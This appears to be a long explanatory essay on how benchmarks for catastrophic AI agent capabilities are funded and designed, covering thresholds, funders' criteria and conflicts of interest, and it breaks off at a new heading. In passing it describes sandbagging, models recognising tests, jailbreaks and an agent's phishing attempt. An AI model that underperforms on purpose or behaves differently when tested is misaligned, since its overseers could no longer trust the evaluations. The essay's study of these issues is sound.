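# Capability benchmarks for AI agents that could cause catastrophic harm: how they are funded, and what makes one a good measure

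## What capability evaluations are and which decisions rest on them

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Companies that build the most advanced AI models run these tests before releasing a model, as do independent groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Many of the tests measure ordinary useful skills like programming. A smaller group measures abilities that could lead to harm on a very large scale: breaking into well-defended computer networks, helping a small group make a biological weapon, or speeding up AI development by doing the work of AI researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, says that companies and governments partly rely on these tests for highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

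The tests increasingly measure AI agents. An agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and lets the model continue over many steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An evaluation is the whole process of measuring an agent, which Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, takes to include the test conditions and how the results are reported.

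### One task, from prompt to score

Many tests of hacking skill use capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from security competitions. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it. Cybench is a benchmark of such tasks. The UK and US government institutes used it to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

In a simple invented task of this type, the evaluator sets up two isolated virtual computers. One hosts a website with a flaw in its login page and the flag in its database, and the other is for the agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the site's address, the goal, a list of tools (such as a command line) and a step limit. The model replies with a command, perhaps to fetch the login page. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's next prompt, and the model replies with another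 command. Some commands reveal nothing useful. If the agent finds that the login form passes typed text straight to the database, it can type an instruction that makes the database print its contents. The loop ends when the model submits a string or runs out of steps. A scoring program compares the string with the flag and gives a score of 1 for a match or 0 otherwise.

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks an agent solves, which depends on the number of attempts, the tools and the budget the evaluator allows. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it will score about 20%. With ten independent attempts, and credit for a single success, it will score 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The first figure is closer to the position of an attacker who gets one try before the defenders react, and the second to that of an attacker who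 can retry without penalty. Readers need to know the test conditions to tell which situation a score describes.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Other tests measure a model's tendencies, such as whether it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth or pursues goals its developer did not intend. Bengio and colleagues call these propensities, as distinct from capabilities. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. The refusal can disappear under a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, or after a thief modifies a stolen copy. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want a "helpful-only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse.

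Evidence about a model's capabilities and evidence about its propensities also play different roles in an argument that the model is safe. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer Anthropic, covers, among other risks, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations using them. Anthropic expects the case that this risk is low to rest at first on the models' limited abilities. As those limits fall away, a developer would have to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence that its models have no propensity to deceive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) follows the same division. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it makes separate claims about how likely they are to be misaligned, meaning to have goals at odds with their developer's. In practice the two kinds of evidence are not fully separate, because a model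 disposed to underperform on purpose in a test would also distort the measurement of its capabilities. Researchers call this behaviour sandbagging and have observed it in experiments.

### The first tests of autonomy

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) set out the field's basic plan. It proposed that developers test both for dangerous capabilities and for a model's inclination to use them, and let the results guide training and release. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The team tested whether the model, inside a simple scaffold, could gain money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep running without human help, and found that it could not. But the team worked with an early version and could not train it further for the tasks, so the result fell well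 short of showing that GPT-4 lacked this ability. ARC Evals later became METR, an independent nonprofit whose measurements developers now routinely cite.

These tests differed from the usual method of the time, which was to ask models questions. MMLU, a standard benchmark from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A correct answer may show knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models can also get such questions right through shortcuts. Even a model that knows how an attack works may not be able to carry one out, because that requires using tools, completing long sequences of steps and recovering from mistakes. In November 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, opened a funding call for benchmarks that test agents.

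### If-then commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set a pattern of if-then commitments that other companies followed. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to put stated safeguards in place once a model reaches a stated level of capability, called the capability threshold. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Anthropic's first version went further, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level.

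People who disagree about the future of AI can sign the same conditional commitment. Someone who expects progress to stall expects to give up nothing, because they think the condition will never be met. Coefficient Giving makes this point and adds that the arrangement works only if someone can tell whether the condition has been met. Sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks of such commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The quality of the tests now matters to regulators too, because the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI.

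Developers set the "if" in different ways. Two smaller frameworks, from xAI and Magic, tied their thresholds to benchmark scores. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it is only as good as the benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic describe a real-world ability and then judge whether the evidence shows that a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet the standard for that level.

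Such a judgement can change within weeks, as it did for OpenAI's model Astra. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal evaluations and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. By September 1, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can discover previously unknown flaws in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out attacks that use them, without a human directing each step. This definition contains no benchmark score, so people have to infer from the scores whether a model has the ability.

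### One threshold in detail: automated AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, sets a threshold for automated research and development. The threshold is met if Anthropic determines that either of two conditions holds. Anthropic says it watches AI research in particular because acceleration there could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

- **Substitution.** Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5.
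- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without them. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

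"Double the rate" means two years of baseline progress in one year. Because progress multiplies, this squares the yearly factor. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, for an effective gain of 9 times. At double the rate, a year brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would be a lower bar, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

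Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical AI development work, carry out ambitious security research, and systematically assess its models' alignment and report the results, subject to outside review. It also recommends a stricter list of measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to that list unilaterally. Its commitments for when a threshold is met are softer than they were in 2023.

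Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. An outside review by METR gives a partial picture of what it has used. The reviewers were given benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how models are progressing, and interviews with researchers, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that quotes the company's filings, reports that in August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the same figures. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant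 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On November 9 Anthropic judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it disclosed in a prospectus for investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the error in any such estimate, and the forecasts behind the November decision are not public. Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

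In the Anthropic case, the measurements did not end the dispute, but they narrowed it to whether a factor just under 2 was really 2. That is a much smaller disagreement than people had about AI research a few years ago. A commenter under Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* argued, roughly, that company frameworks are "safety-washing" and that benchmarks such as Cybench or RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, support no conclusions relevant to decisions. The reply was that these benchmarks are useful if imperfect proxies, that they already inform company policies and governance proposals, and that they must become harder and more robust before anyone can rely on them. The Anthropic case fits the reply better than the criticism.

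### The evaluation gap and the two errors

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They give three causes. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to. Second, even a valid score may not predict how a model behaves in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Third, nobody can foresee every way people will use a model or every way it will fail.

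A test score can overstate or understate what an agent can do outside the test. Test tasks are often tidier than real work, which may make the score too high. The score may also be too low if the evaluator uses a poor scaffold, or if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. A developer relying on the score can therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real danger.

A false alarm wastes time and money and keeps useful services from people. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, while more than 100 additional employees moved to safety work. No test result or incident prompted this delay, but it gives an idea of how disruptive a false alarm could be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks substantial in an industry where often only a few months separate the leading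 US companies. Safeguards use resources even when they don't delay training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Governments that act on a false alarm risk entrenching rules that do not work.

Missing a danger can allow harm that safeguards would have prevented, and some of that harm may be irreversible. Developers can also discover a danger too late. Zinner notes that Anthropic first warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration of its research only after the fact, and a week later added that this had already happened. Benchmark trends cover models whose research is finished, so a developer that waits for a clear trend will tend to decide late.

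How much evidence should trigger a response depends on how large the burden of the response is relative to the harm it would prevent. Suppose extra safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and would fully prevent a harm of 100 units. They are worthwhile once the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1%. If halting development would prevent the same harm but impose a burden of 10 units, the chance must exceed 10%. Nobody knows the true figures, even roughly. But the arithmetic explains why several developers in 2025 applied stronger safeguards when they could not rule a capability out, and why a halt calls for stronger evidence.

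Most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, in lost sales and time, while a missed danger mostly harms outsiders. Coefficient Giving concludes that developers have an incentive to play down their models' risks, and that relying only on their internal evaluations creates a conflict of interest.

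## Who pays for agent benchmarks and what they ask for

One remedy for this conflict of interest is for someone other than the developer to pay for the tests. Coefficient Giving has published two calls for proposals for agent benchmarks, in November 2023 and February 2025, both under its old name. METR, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run tests themselves and have also offered to pay outsiders to build them. All four organisations have written down what they want in a test. Their lists overlap a good deal, but they plan to use the tests for different purposes, so they disagree about, for example, how many tasks a benchmark needs and whether people may do the grading.

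### Benchmarks meant to settle an argument

Open Philanthropy thought that existing benchmarks could not resolve experts' disagreement about AI agents. In 2023 some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others expected a modest effect on a few sectors before the technology ran into basic limits. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts who worried about catastrophe and experts who were sceptical made the same forecasts for scores on two standard question-and-answer benchmarks, but disagreed about what those scores meant for the world.

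The funder wanted benchmarks on which high scores would make sceptics much more open to the idea that agents could soon automate important professions or pose catastrophic risks, and low scores would reassure worried experts for the time being. The few agent benchmarks that existed did neither. Some used text adventures or video games, whose connection to real work is debatable. Others used errands such as finding a simple fact on the web, which an agent could do perfectly while still being far from able to do anything dangerous.

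Applicants had to produce a set of tasks for agents, along with results from at least one agent. The funder excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents, and tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. It offered $0.3 million to $3 million per project over six months to two years, and closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. It gave priority to three properties, which it called the "three Cs":

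- **Construct validity** is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The funder preferred tasks that come up in a real profession, and held games to a higher bar.
- **Consequential tasks** are ones that would matter a great deal if an agent could do them. The funder's example was a proposal by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. It did not insist on anything so ambitious, but the hardest tasks were to take a typical expert in a well-paid and fairly common profession at least a few hours.
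- **A continuous scale** means that scores rise gradually as agents improve. Several benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50% in a short time, which gives little warning. The funder suggested partial credit, a range of difficulties, and tasks with no natural ceiling, such as improving the performance of a small AI model.

Partial credit is easiest to illustrate with a long task. In one early test, an agent built on GPT-4 tried to trick a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the target and wrote a reasonable email, but its imitation website was unconvincing. Pass-or-fail scoring would give the attempt a zero, while partial credit would record how far the agent got.

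To get the three Cs, the funder was willing to give up other things that benchmark builders usually want. It would accept tasks that took hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run, needed human graders, or gave different results each time. It would also accept benchmarks with only ten or twenty tasks, although small benchmarks give noisy scores. If an agent can solve half of all tasks of some type, its score on a random sample of 20 will typically miss 50% by about 11 percentage points, compared with under 2 points on a sample of 1,000.

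That much noise is tolerable if the question is whether agents can do a kind of work at all, but it fits less well with the third C. On a ten-task benchmark scored pass or fail, each extra success moves the score by 10 points, so a small benchmark needs partial credit for its score to rise smoothly.

### From large impact to catastrophic risk

By February 2025 the benchmarks from the first call were already becoming too easy. Coefficient Giving cites LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills partly funded by that call, as an example. The UK and US government institutes had used it alongside Cybench, and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench, also from the first call, had harder tasks, but it measured only a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and did not directly test whether an agent could discover the kind of unknown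 flaw that elite attackers look for.

The role of the tests had changed as well. If-then commitments had spread in the meantime, so scores now had to support decisions as well as inform a debate. The new call offered larger grants, from $200,000 to $5 million according to Open Philanthropy, and narrowed the subject. The first call had covered any very large effect on the world, including the automation of ordinary jobs. The second asked for abilities directly relevant to global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on an enormous scale, such as threats to billions of lives. It named four:

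- automating the work of top AI researchers and engineers;
- adapting quickly to unfamiliar environments with opponents in them, and winning;
- undermining human oversight, for example through scheming or persuasion;
- attacking computer systems, across every stage of an attack.

Applicants could propose another ability if they had a threat model (a stated chain of steps leading to a harm) that required it.

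The most demanding new requirement was that tests should be able to rule a risk in, meaning show that an agent has a dangerous ability. Fairly easy tasks can rule a risk out by showing that an agent very probably lacks the ability. For example, an agent that cannot find a flaw in a simple website is unlikely to be able to break into a bank. But an agent that does find the flaw may still be unable to break into a bank, so ruling a risk in takes much harder tasks. Coefficient Giving now wanted the hardest tasks to challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, up from a few hours for a typical expert in the first call. It thought that ruling a risk in would probably also require adversarial testing, tests after release and close work with specialists.

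The funder kept construct validity from its first list but made fine-grained scoring a bonus instead of a priority. This fits the change of purpose. Fine-grained scores help forecasters see a trend, whereas someone deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold mainly needs tasks that are hard enough. The funder also became stricter about method. In 2023 it was willing to give up exact reproducibility, but in 2025 it required builders to document the test conditions, keep representative tasks private, and measure whether scores differed between the private and public tasks.

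Besides benchmarks, the second call offered money for research on how to interpret and predict test results, and for ways to let outsiders test a model without putting its security at risk. A benchmark is of little use to a regulator who cannot access the model or does not know how much better the model would do with a better scaffold.

### What the money bought

The public records of the grants are brief. Good Ventures, the foundation that has provided most of the funder's money, gives an amount and a sentence or two on the purpose in both *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* and *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* reproduces a similar record.

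| Recipient | Led by | Amount | Subject of the benchmark | Call | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | Percy Liang | $2,937,000 | Cybersecurity | 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University, with New Foundry | Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Algorithmic Research Group | Not named | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | 2023 | Good Ventures |
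| Princeton University | Arvind Narayanan | $863,143 | AI research and development | 2023 | Longterm Wiki |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Graham Neubig | $547,452 | Web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants | 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of California, Berkeley | Dawn Song | $3,390,000 | A complete cyberattack | 2025 | Good Ventures |

Princeton received another $1,045,620 from the 2023 call, for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. With that grant, the six awards from this first call come to about $8.5 million, roughly a third of the call's total. Well over half of the $8.5 million went to cybersecurity.

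The clearest product is Cybench, from Liang's group at Stanford. The grant to Berkeley fills one of the gaps Coefficient Giving saw in it. A capture-the-flag task usually covers one part of an attack, while Song's project aims to cover the full "kill chain", the series of stages from scouting a target to doing the damage. It runs for three years from June 2025. Agents have improved so fast that its builders will have to design tasks well beyond what models could do when the project began.

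Some other grants in mid-2025 aimed to make results more trustworthy. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks* lists $1,922,145 for a Stanford project, led by Tatsunori Hashimoto, on measurement methods that are less sensitive to factors such as style. Good Ventures also lists $10,943,400 to the nonprofit OpenMined for "secure enclaves", isolated parts of a computer where a tester could run a private test on a private model without either side seeing the other's files. The OpenMined grant is three times the largest benchmark grant in the table, which suggests that by 2025 the funder thought solving the access problem would take at least as much money as writing good tasks.

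Studies of what happens when people use AI received much less funding. Alongside the 2023 benchmark call, the funder ran a companion call for other research on the real-world effects of language models, including the controlled trials and expert surveys that the benchmark call had excluded. The companion call closed after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving, less than a tenth of what the benchmarks received. This imbalance is awkward because, without such studies, it is hard to know what a benchmark score implies outside the test.

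UK AISI bought tests in much smaller pieces. In late 2024 it invited people to submit designs for tests of autonomous agents. It gave successful applicants £2,000 for computing costs and expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a finished task, at £100 to £200 per hour of development. It also offered to buy or license scaffolds, so that its tests would not underestimate the models' abilities. METR ran a similar bounty and gave $4,500 as an example of what it might pay for a good task. Small payments let an institute collect tasks from many specialists, including people who would not apply for a million-dollar grant. They are less suited to a project like Berkeley's, where one team has to build a whole network for agents to attack.

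### Where the lists of criteria disagree

METR's *Desiderata* describes what METR wanted from people who submitted tasks. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which Black, Arbeid and colleagues wrote for UK AISI, separates the requirements that every submission must meet from recommendations. Anthropic's 2024 *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* gives ten principles drawn from the company's own trial and error.

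| Criterion | Open Philanthropy, 2023 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | METR | Anthropic | Black and colleagues, UK AISI | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Any very large effect on the world | Catastrophic risks | General ability to achieve goals | Danger levels in its own policy, plus other topics | Autonomous agents | Broad skill or specific danger |
| Difficulty of the hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Days or more for a world-class expert | Over 20 hours for a professional | Expert level or a set danger level | Enough to last 12–24 months | How far ahead of current models to aim |
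| Number of tasks | 10 or 20 can be enough | No figure | No figure | 1,000 or 10,000 preferred | No figure | A few long tasks or many short ones |
| Grading | People may grade | Fine-grained preferred | Automatic and fine-grained preferred | Automatic where possible | Automatic required, pass or fail recommended | Human judgement and partial credit |
| Repeated runs | May vary | Conditions documented | Should behave the same | Should be reproducible | Should behave the same | Realism or consistency |
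| Content of a task | Work from a real profession | Hard steps that the agent must link together | Everyday practical obstacles | A realistic threat | One ability at a time | Messy work or a clean test |

Most of these disagreements come from how each organisation uses its tests. UK AISI and Anthropic have to run the same tests on each new model, and using a panel of human graders every time would soon become a burden. Black and colleagues therefore require fully automatic scoring, and Anthropic wants tests that need minimal setup. In 2023 the funder wanted evidence strong enough to persuade a sceptic, and could wait for it.

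Coefficient Giving and METR disagree more deeply about what to test. Coefficient Giving prefers tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of the general skills that underlie them. METR doubts that anyone can establish safety by ruling out dangers one at a time, because an agent that can complete a wide variety of expert projects lasting several days, in fields from programming to business, could probably do harm in ways nobody thought to test. METR therefore judges a task by whether an agent's success would be scary or its failure reassuring, even if the task matches no particular threat. I expect METR's approach to work better for ruling out risks and Coefficient Giving's to work better for confirming them.

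METR and UK AISI also disagree about what should make a task hard. METR likes tasks in which much of the difficulty comes from mundane problems, such as a broken programming environment, unhelpful search results or data that needs cleaning. Real projects are full of such problems, and an agent has to handle them to make much progress. Black and colleagues want each test to measure one ability and to leave out anything unrelated that could lower the score. A very strict answer format, for example, could make a model that is good at hacking look bad at it. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because real work requires an agent to deal with misleading search results but not with overly strict answer formats. UK AISI also recommends pairing separate subtasks with one task that runs from beginning to end.

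A realistic task can also fail because the model refuses to attempt it. METR suggests testing the same skill with a request that looks harmless. For example, a tester can give an agent a model trained to refuse to talk about mathematics and ask the agent to undo that training, instead of asking it to strip a model's safety training so that criminals can use the model. The technical work is much the same.

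Practical constraints can decide which abilities get measured, as with persuasion. Coefficient Giving lists it among the abilities that could undermine oversight, and Anthropic asked for tests of manipulation. METR agreed that persuasion matters to many threat models but said it was unlikely to accept persuasion tasks because they are very hard to score objectively. If every funder insisted on automatic scoring, some dangerous abilities would go untested because they involve people.

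### Funding in 2026

The 2025 call for evaluations has closed. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, invited many kinds of projects to reduce catastrophic risk from AI and did not focus on tests in particular. Commercial money has become available for agent benchmarks in general. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, committed $3 million to open benchmarks and began reviewing applications in March 2026, according to Granted AI. Snorkel wants tests of tool use, recovery from errors and completion of complex workflows, which businesses need to know about before they rely on agents. Some of these skills also matter for dangerous tasks, but a business has little reason to pay for a test of whether an agent could evade human oversight.

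UK AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research. In the European Union, private donors are paying for tests that a public regulator needs. The EU's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards on manipulation by AI but lacks the capacity to do so, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge reports a $500,000 grant to the research nonprofit FAR.AI for tests that FAR.AI is developing for a consortium of the AI Office.

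Upkeep is also hard to fund. Benchmarks need repairs because changes in other software break old test code. Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests that run on UK AISI's free testing software, and its maintainers have appealed for money on the crowdfunding site Manifund. They list UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and METR among the users. All users benefit when a test is repaired, whoever paid for it, so each has a reason to let others pay. A new benchmark, by contrast, brings its makers a paper and some prestige.

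### The worry that better benchmarks speed up AI

A benchmark shows developers where their agents fail, which can help them improve the agents. Ajeya Cotra, who drafted most of the 2023 call, thought good results might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, and that researchers might use the scores to choose between model designs and training methods. She expected her programme to bring superhuman AI sooner, but still favoured it because better measurements could convince people that very powerful AI was near, if it was, and because precautions tied to capabilities require someone to measure those capabilities.

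Before publishing the call, Cotra checked whether informed colleagues would want to stop it. She had in mind the "unilateralist's curse". If several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even when most of the others think it harmful. She emailed 47 relatively senior people who had spent several years working full-time on reducing existential risk from AI. Thirty replied. Of these, 25 were positive about the plan or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

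A critic replied that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, picked the respondents herself, and opened her email by saying she wanted to launch the call. The replies were also not anonymous. These are fair criticisms, and it is hard to say how much they matter. The low response rate matters less. Even if all 17 non-respondents had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 people asked would still have been in favour. Pressure to please a funder could have changed some answers from negative to positive, but it would have had to change many to hide a majority against the plan. The respondents also all worked on reducing the risks of AI, which makes them more likely than most people to object to speeding up its development.

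The survey asked whether the call would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else Cotra could do with her time. One strong supporter thought there was about a 50% chance that she had something better to do.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, was one of the four without an idea. He saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security by failing to measure the real problems. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do if evaluations did measure them. He preferred efforts to put hard limits on capabilities, which tests might help set and enforce.

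The second call answers part of this complaint, because tests that can rule a risk in are less likely to reassure people wrongly, if builders can make them. The other part has held up better. Developers now have plans for what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows that a company will sometimes declare that one has. But the companies write the plans and can weaken them, as Anthropic has done with its promise to pause. Open Philanthropy answered a similar complaint in 2025 by saying that the labs were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not settle these decisions in the long term. If so, the value of the benchmarks depends a good deal on whether governments act on the results.

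Another complaint was that some of the money went to people who build autonomous agents. A critic pointed to Narasimhan, whose Princeton project received about $1 million. Neubig, who received $547,452 at Carnegie Mellon, co-founded a company that develops an open-source software agent. Building a benchmark usually requires some work on agents, because a clumsy agent would make the underlying model look weaker than it is. Max Nadeau, who helped write the 2023 call, had said in a webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. One commenter said that benchmarks are unusually safe to fund from such people, since a funder can easily see whether they delivered one. The same commenter thought the work might draw them away from more harmful projects, but was mildly sceptical that the benchmarks would be good enough to justify their cost.

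Oliver Habryka, who also answered Cotra's survey, distinguished grants by the size of the training run they would fund. A grant for a $5 million run to train language models on many game environments would seem bad to him, but smaller runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine. This distinction seems sensible because adapting an existing model for a test adds little to what companies already do, whereas a large training run could produce new methods that others copy.

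How much a benchmark speeds up AI development also depends on what it measures. Developers already have plenty of tests of programming and office work, so another one probably changes their progress very little. Few customers want an agent that is good at deceiving its overseers, so a test of that ability gives developers little commercial help. Tests of AI research ability are the difficult case because they provide early warning of a danger that could bring on others, but also measure a skill that developers have strong economic reasons to improve. The 2025 call listed them first.

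Open Philanthropy's webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggest that builders can reduce the risk by keeping a benchmark private. Privacy also keeps the answers out of training data. But sceptics who cannot look at the tasks have less reason to change their minds when an agent solves them, and persuading sceptics is one of the main reasons for having the benchmark.

### When the tested company pays

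Under its initiative, Anthropic set the criteria, offered the money and planned to use the tests on its own models. Applicants would start with a pilot lasting a few weeks, after which Anthropic would either expand the project or sign a letter of intent to buy the result, according to The Stack. Anthropic's staff would advise the builders. There are good reasons for this arrangement, since Anthropic says a test usually needs several rounds of revision, and few outsiders know as much about how the models behave. The builders could also sell or give their tests to others, so Anthropic would not necessarily control them. But a builder who hopes for another contract has a reason not to produce a test that causes trouble for the buyer, and the buyer learns in detail what the test contains.

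The problem is worse when the company that funds a benchmark also runs the test and announces the score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult unpublished mathematics problems made by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. When OpenAI reported a large jump on the benchmark for its model o3, it had run the test itself and had access to the benchmark, as Coefficient Giving notes. It had also let o3 use much more computing power per answer than the models it was compared with. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but outsiders had no good way to check.

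The builder of a benchmark can allow such a check by withholding some problems from the sponsor. If a model does much better on the problems the sponsor has seen, something is wrong, but if it does equally well on both sets, the sponsor's access probably did not matter. Withholding problems takes little effort and also protects the sponsor, because a genuine improvement becomes harder to dismiss. Running the withheld problems without the sponsor's involvement would also show how much computing power each model received.

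Epoch also received general support from Open Philanthropy in 2025, according to Granted AI, which quotes Epoch as saying that it relies mainly on donors. An organisation with several backers can more easily refuse a sponsor's terms, but it can still be in a weak position if a particular benchmark depends on a single backer.

Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR said its early work with developers took place under non-disclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team access like that of its employees and is in early discussions with other organisations. This should improve the tests. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, so an evaluator may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement. A legal right of access would remove that worry.

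Philanthropic funders have their own interests and connections. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began, so she excluded METR's predecessor from the 2023 call. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in a footnote. The call still recommended METR's materials to applicants, which helped spread METR's way of building tests. I see no sign that this harmed the results, and METR had some of the few usable materials at the time. But the field's main funder and one of its main evaluators were less independent of each other than they appeared.

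A funder motivated by fear of catastrophe may also prefer tests that produce alarming scores, which would be the opposite of a developer's bias. Open Philanthropy's rule that a low score should reassure worried experts partly guards against this, as does letting sceptics examine the tasks.

Developers do not generally claim that they alone should judge their own models. In a separate statement on third-party testing, Anthropic says it is not enough for testing to depend on the decisions of individual companies, and compares what is needed to the rules for medicines, cars and aircraft. Besides paying for tests, someone has to decide what a score means. Anthropic observes in its principles that when models have done very well on a safety test, experts have usually concluded that doing well on that version was not enough to worry them. They may well have been right, since many early tests were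 too easy. But when a company reaches this conclusion about its own model after seeing the score, outsiders can't easily tell whether the test was poor or the result was inconvenient. They can tell if independent experts write down beforehand which score would worry them.

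## What it means for an agent to have a dangerous ability

Experts who specify in advance which score would worry them must first decide what the score is evidence of. A test run shows only whether the agent found the flaw with a particular scaffold, prompt and budget. A regulator wants to know about the agent's ability, meaning what it would do across a range of conditions, most of which nobody has tried. Abilities resemble properties such as fragility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an agent may be able to break into a hospital's network even if nobody ever asks it to.

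Cognitive scientists call observed behaviour "performance" and the underlying knowledge or capacity "competence". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should keep the two apart, as psychologists do when they study infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

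Sometimes a failure does show that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but that may just be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure is better evidence than other chimpanzees' failure to speak, because his vocal tract can't explain it. Similarly, if an AI agent fails a hacking task because its command line keeps crashing, we learn almost nothing about its hacking ability. We learn a lot more if it fails with working tools, a good prompt and plenty of time.

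### Success when trying

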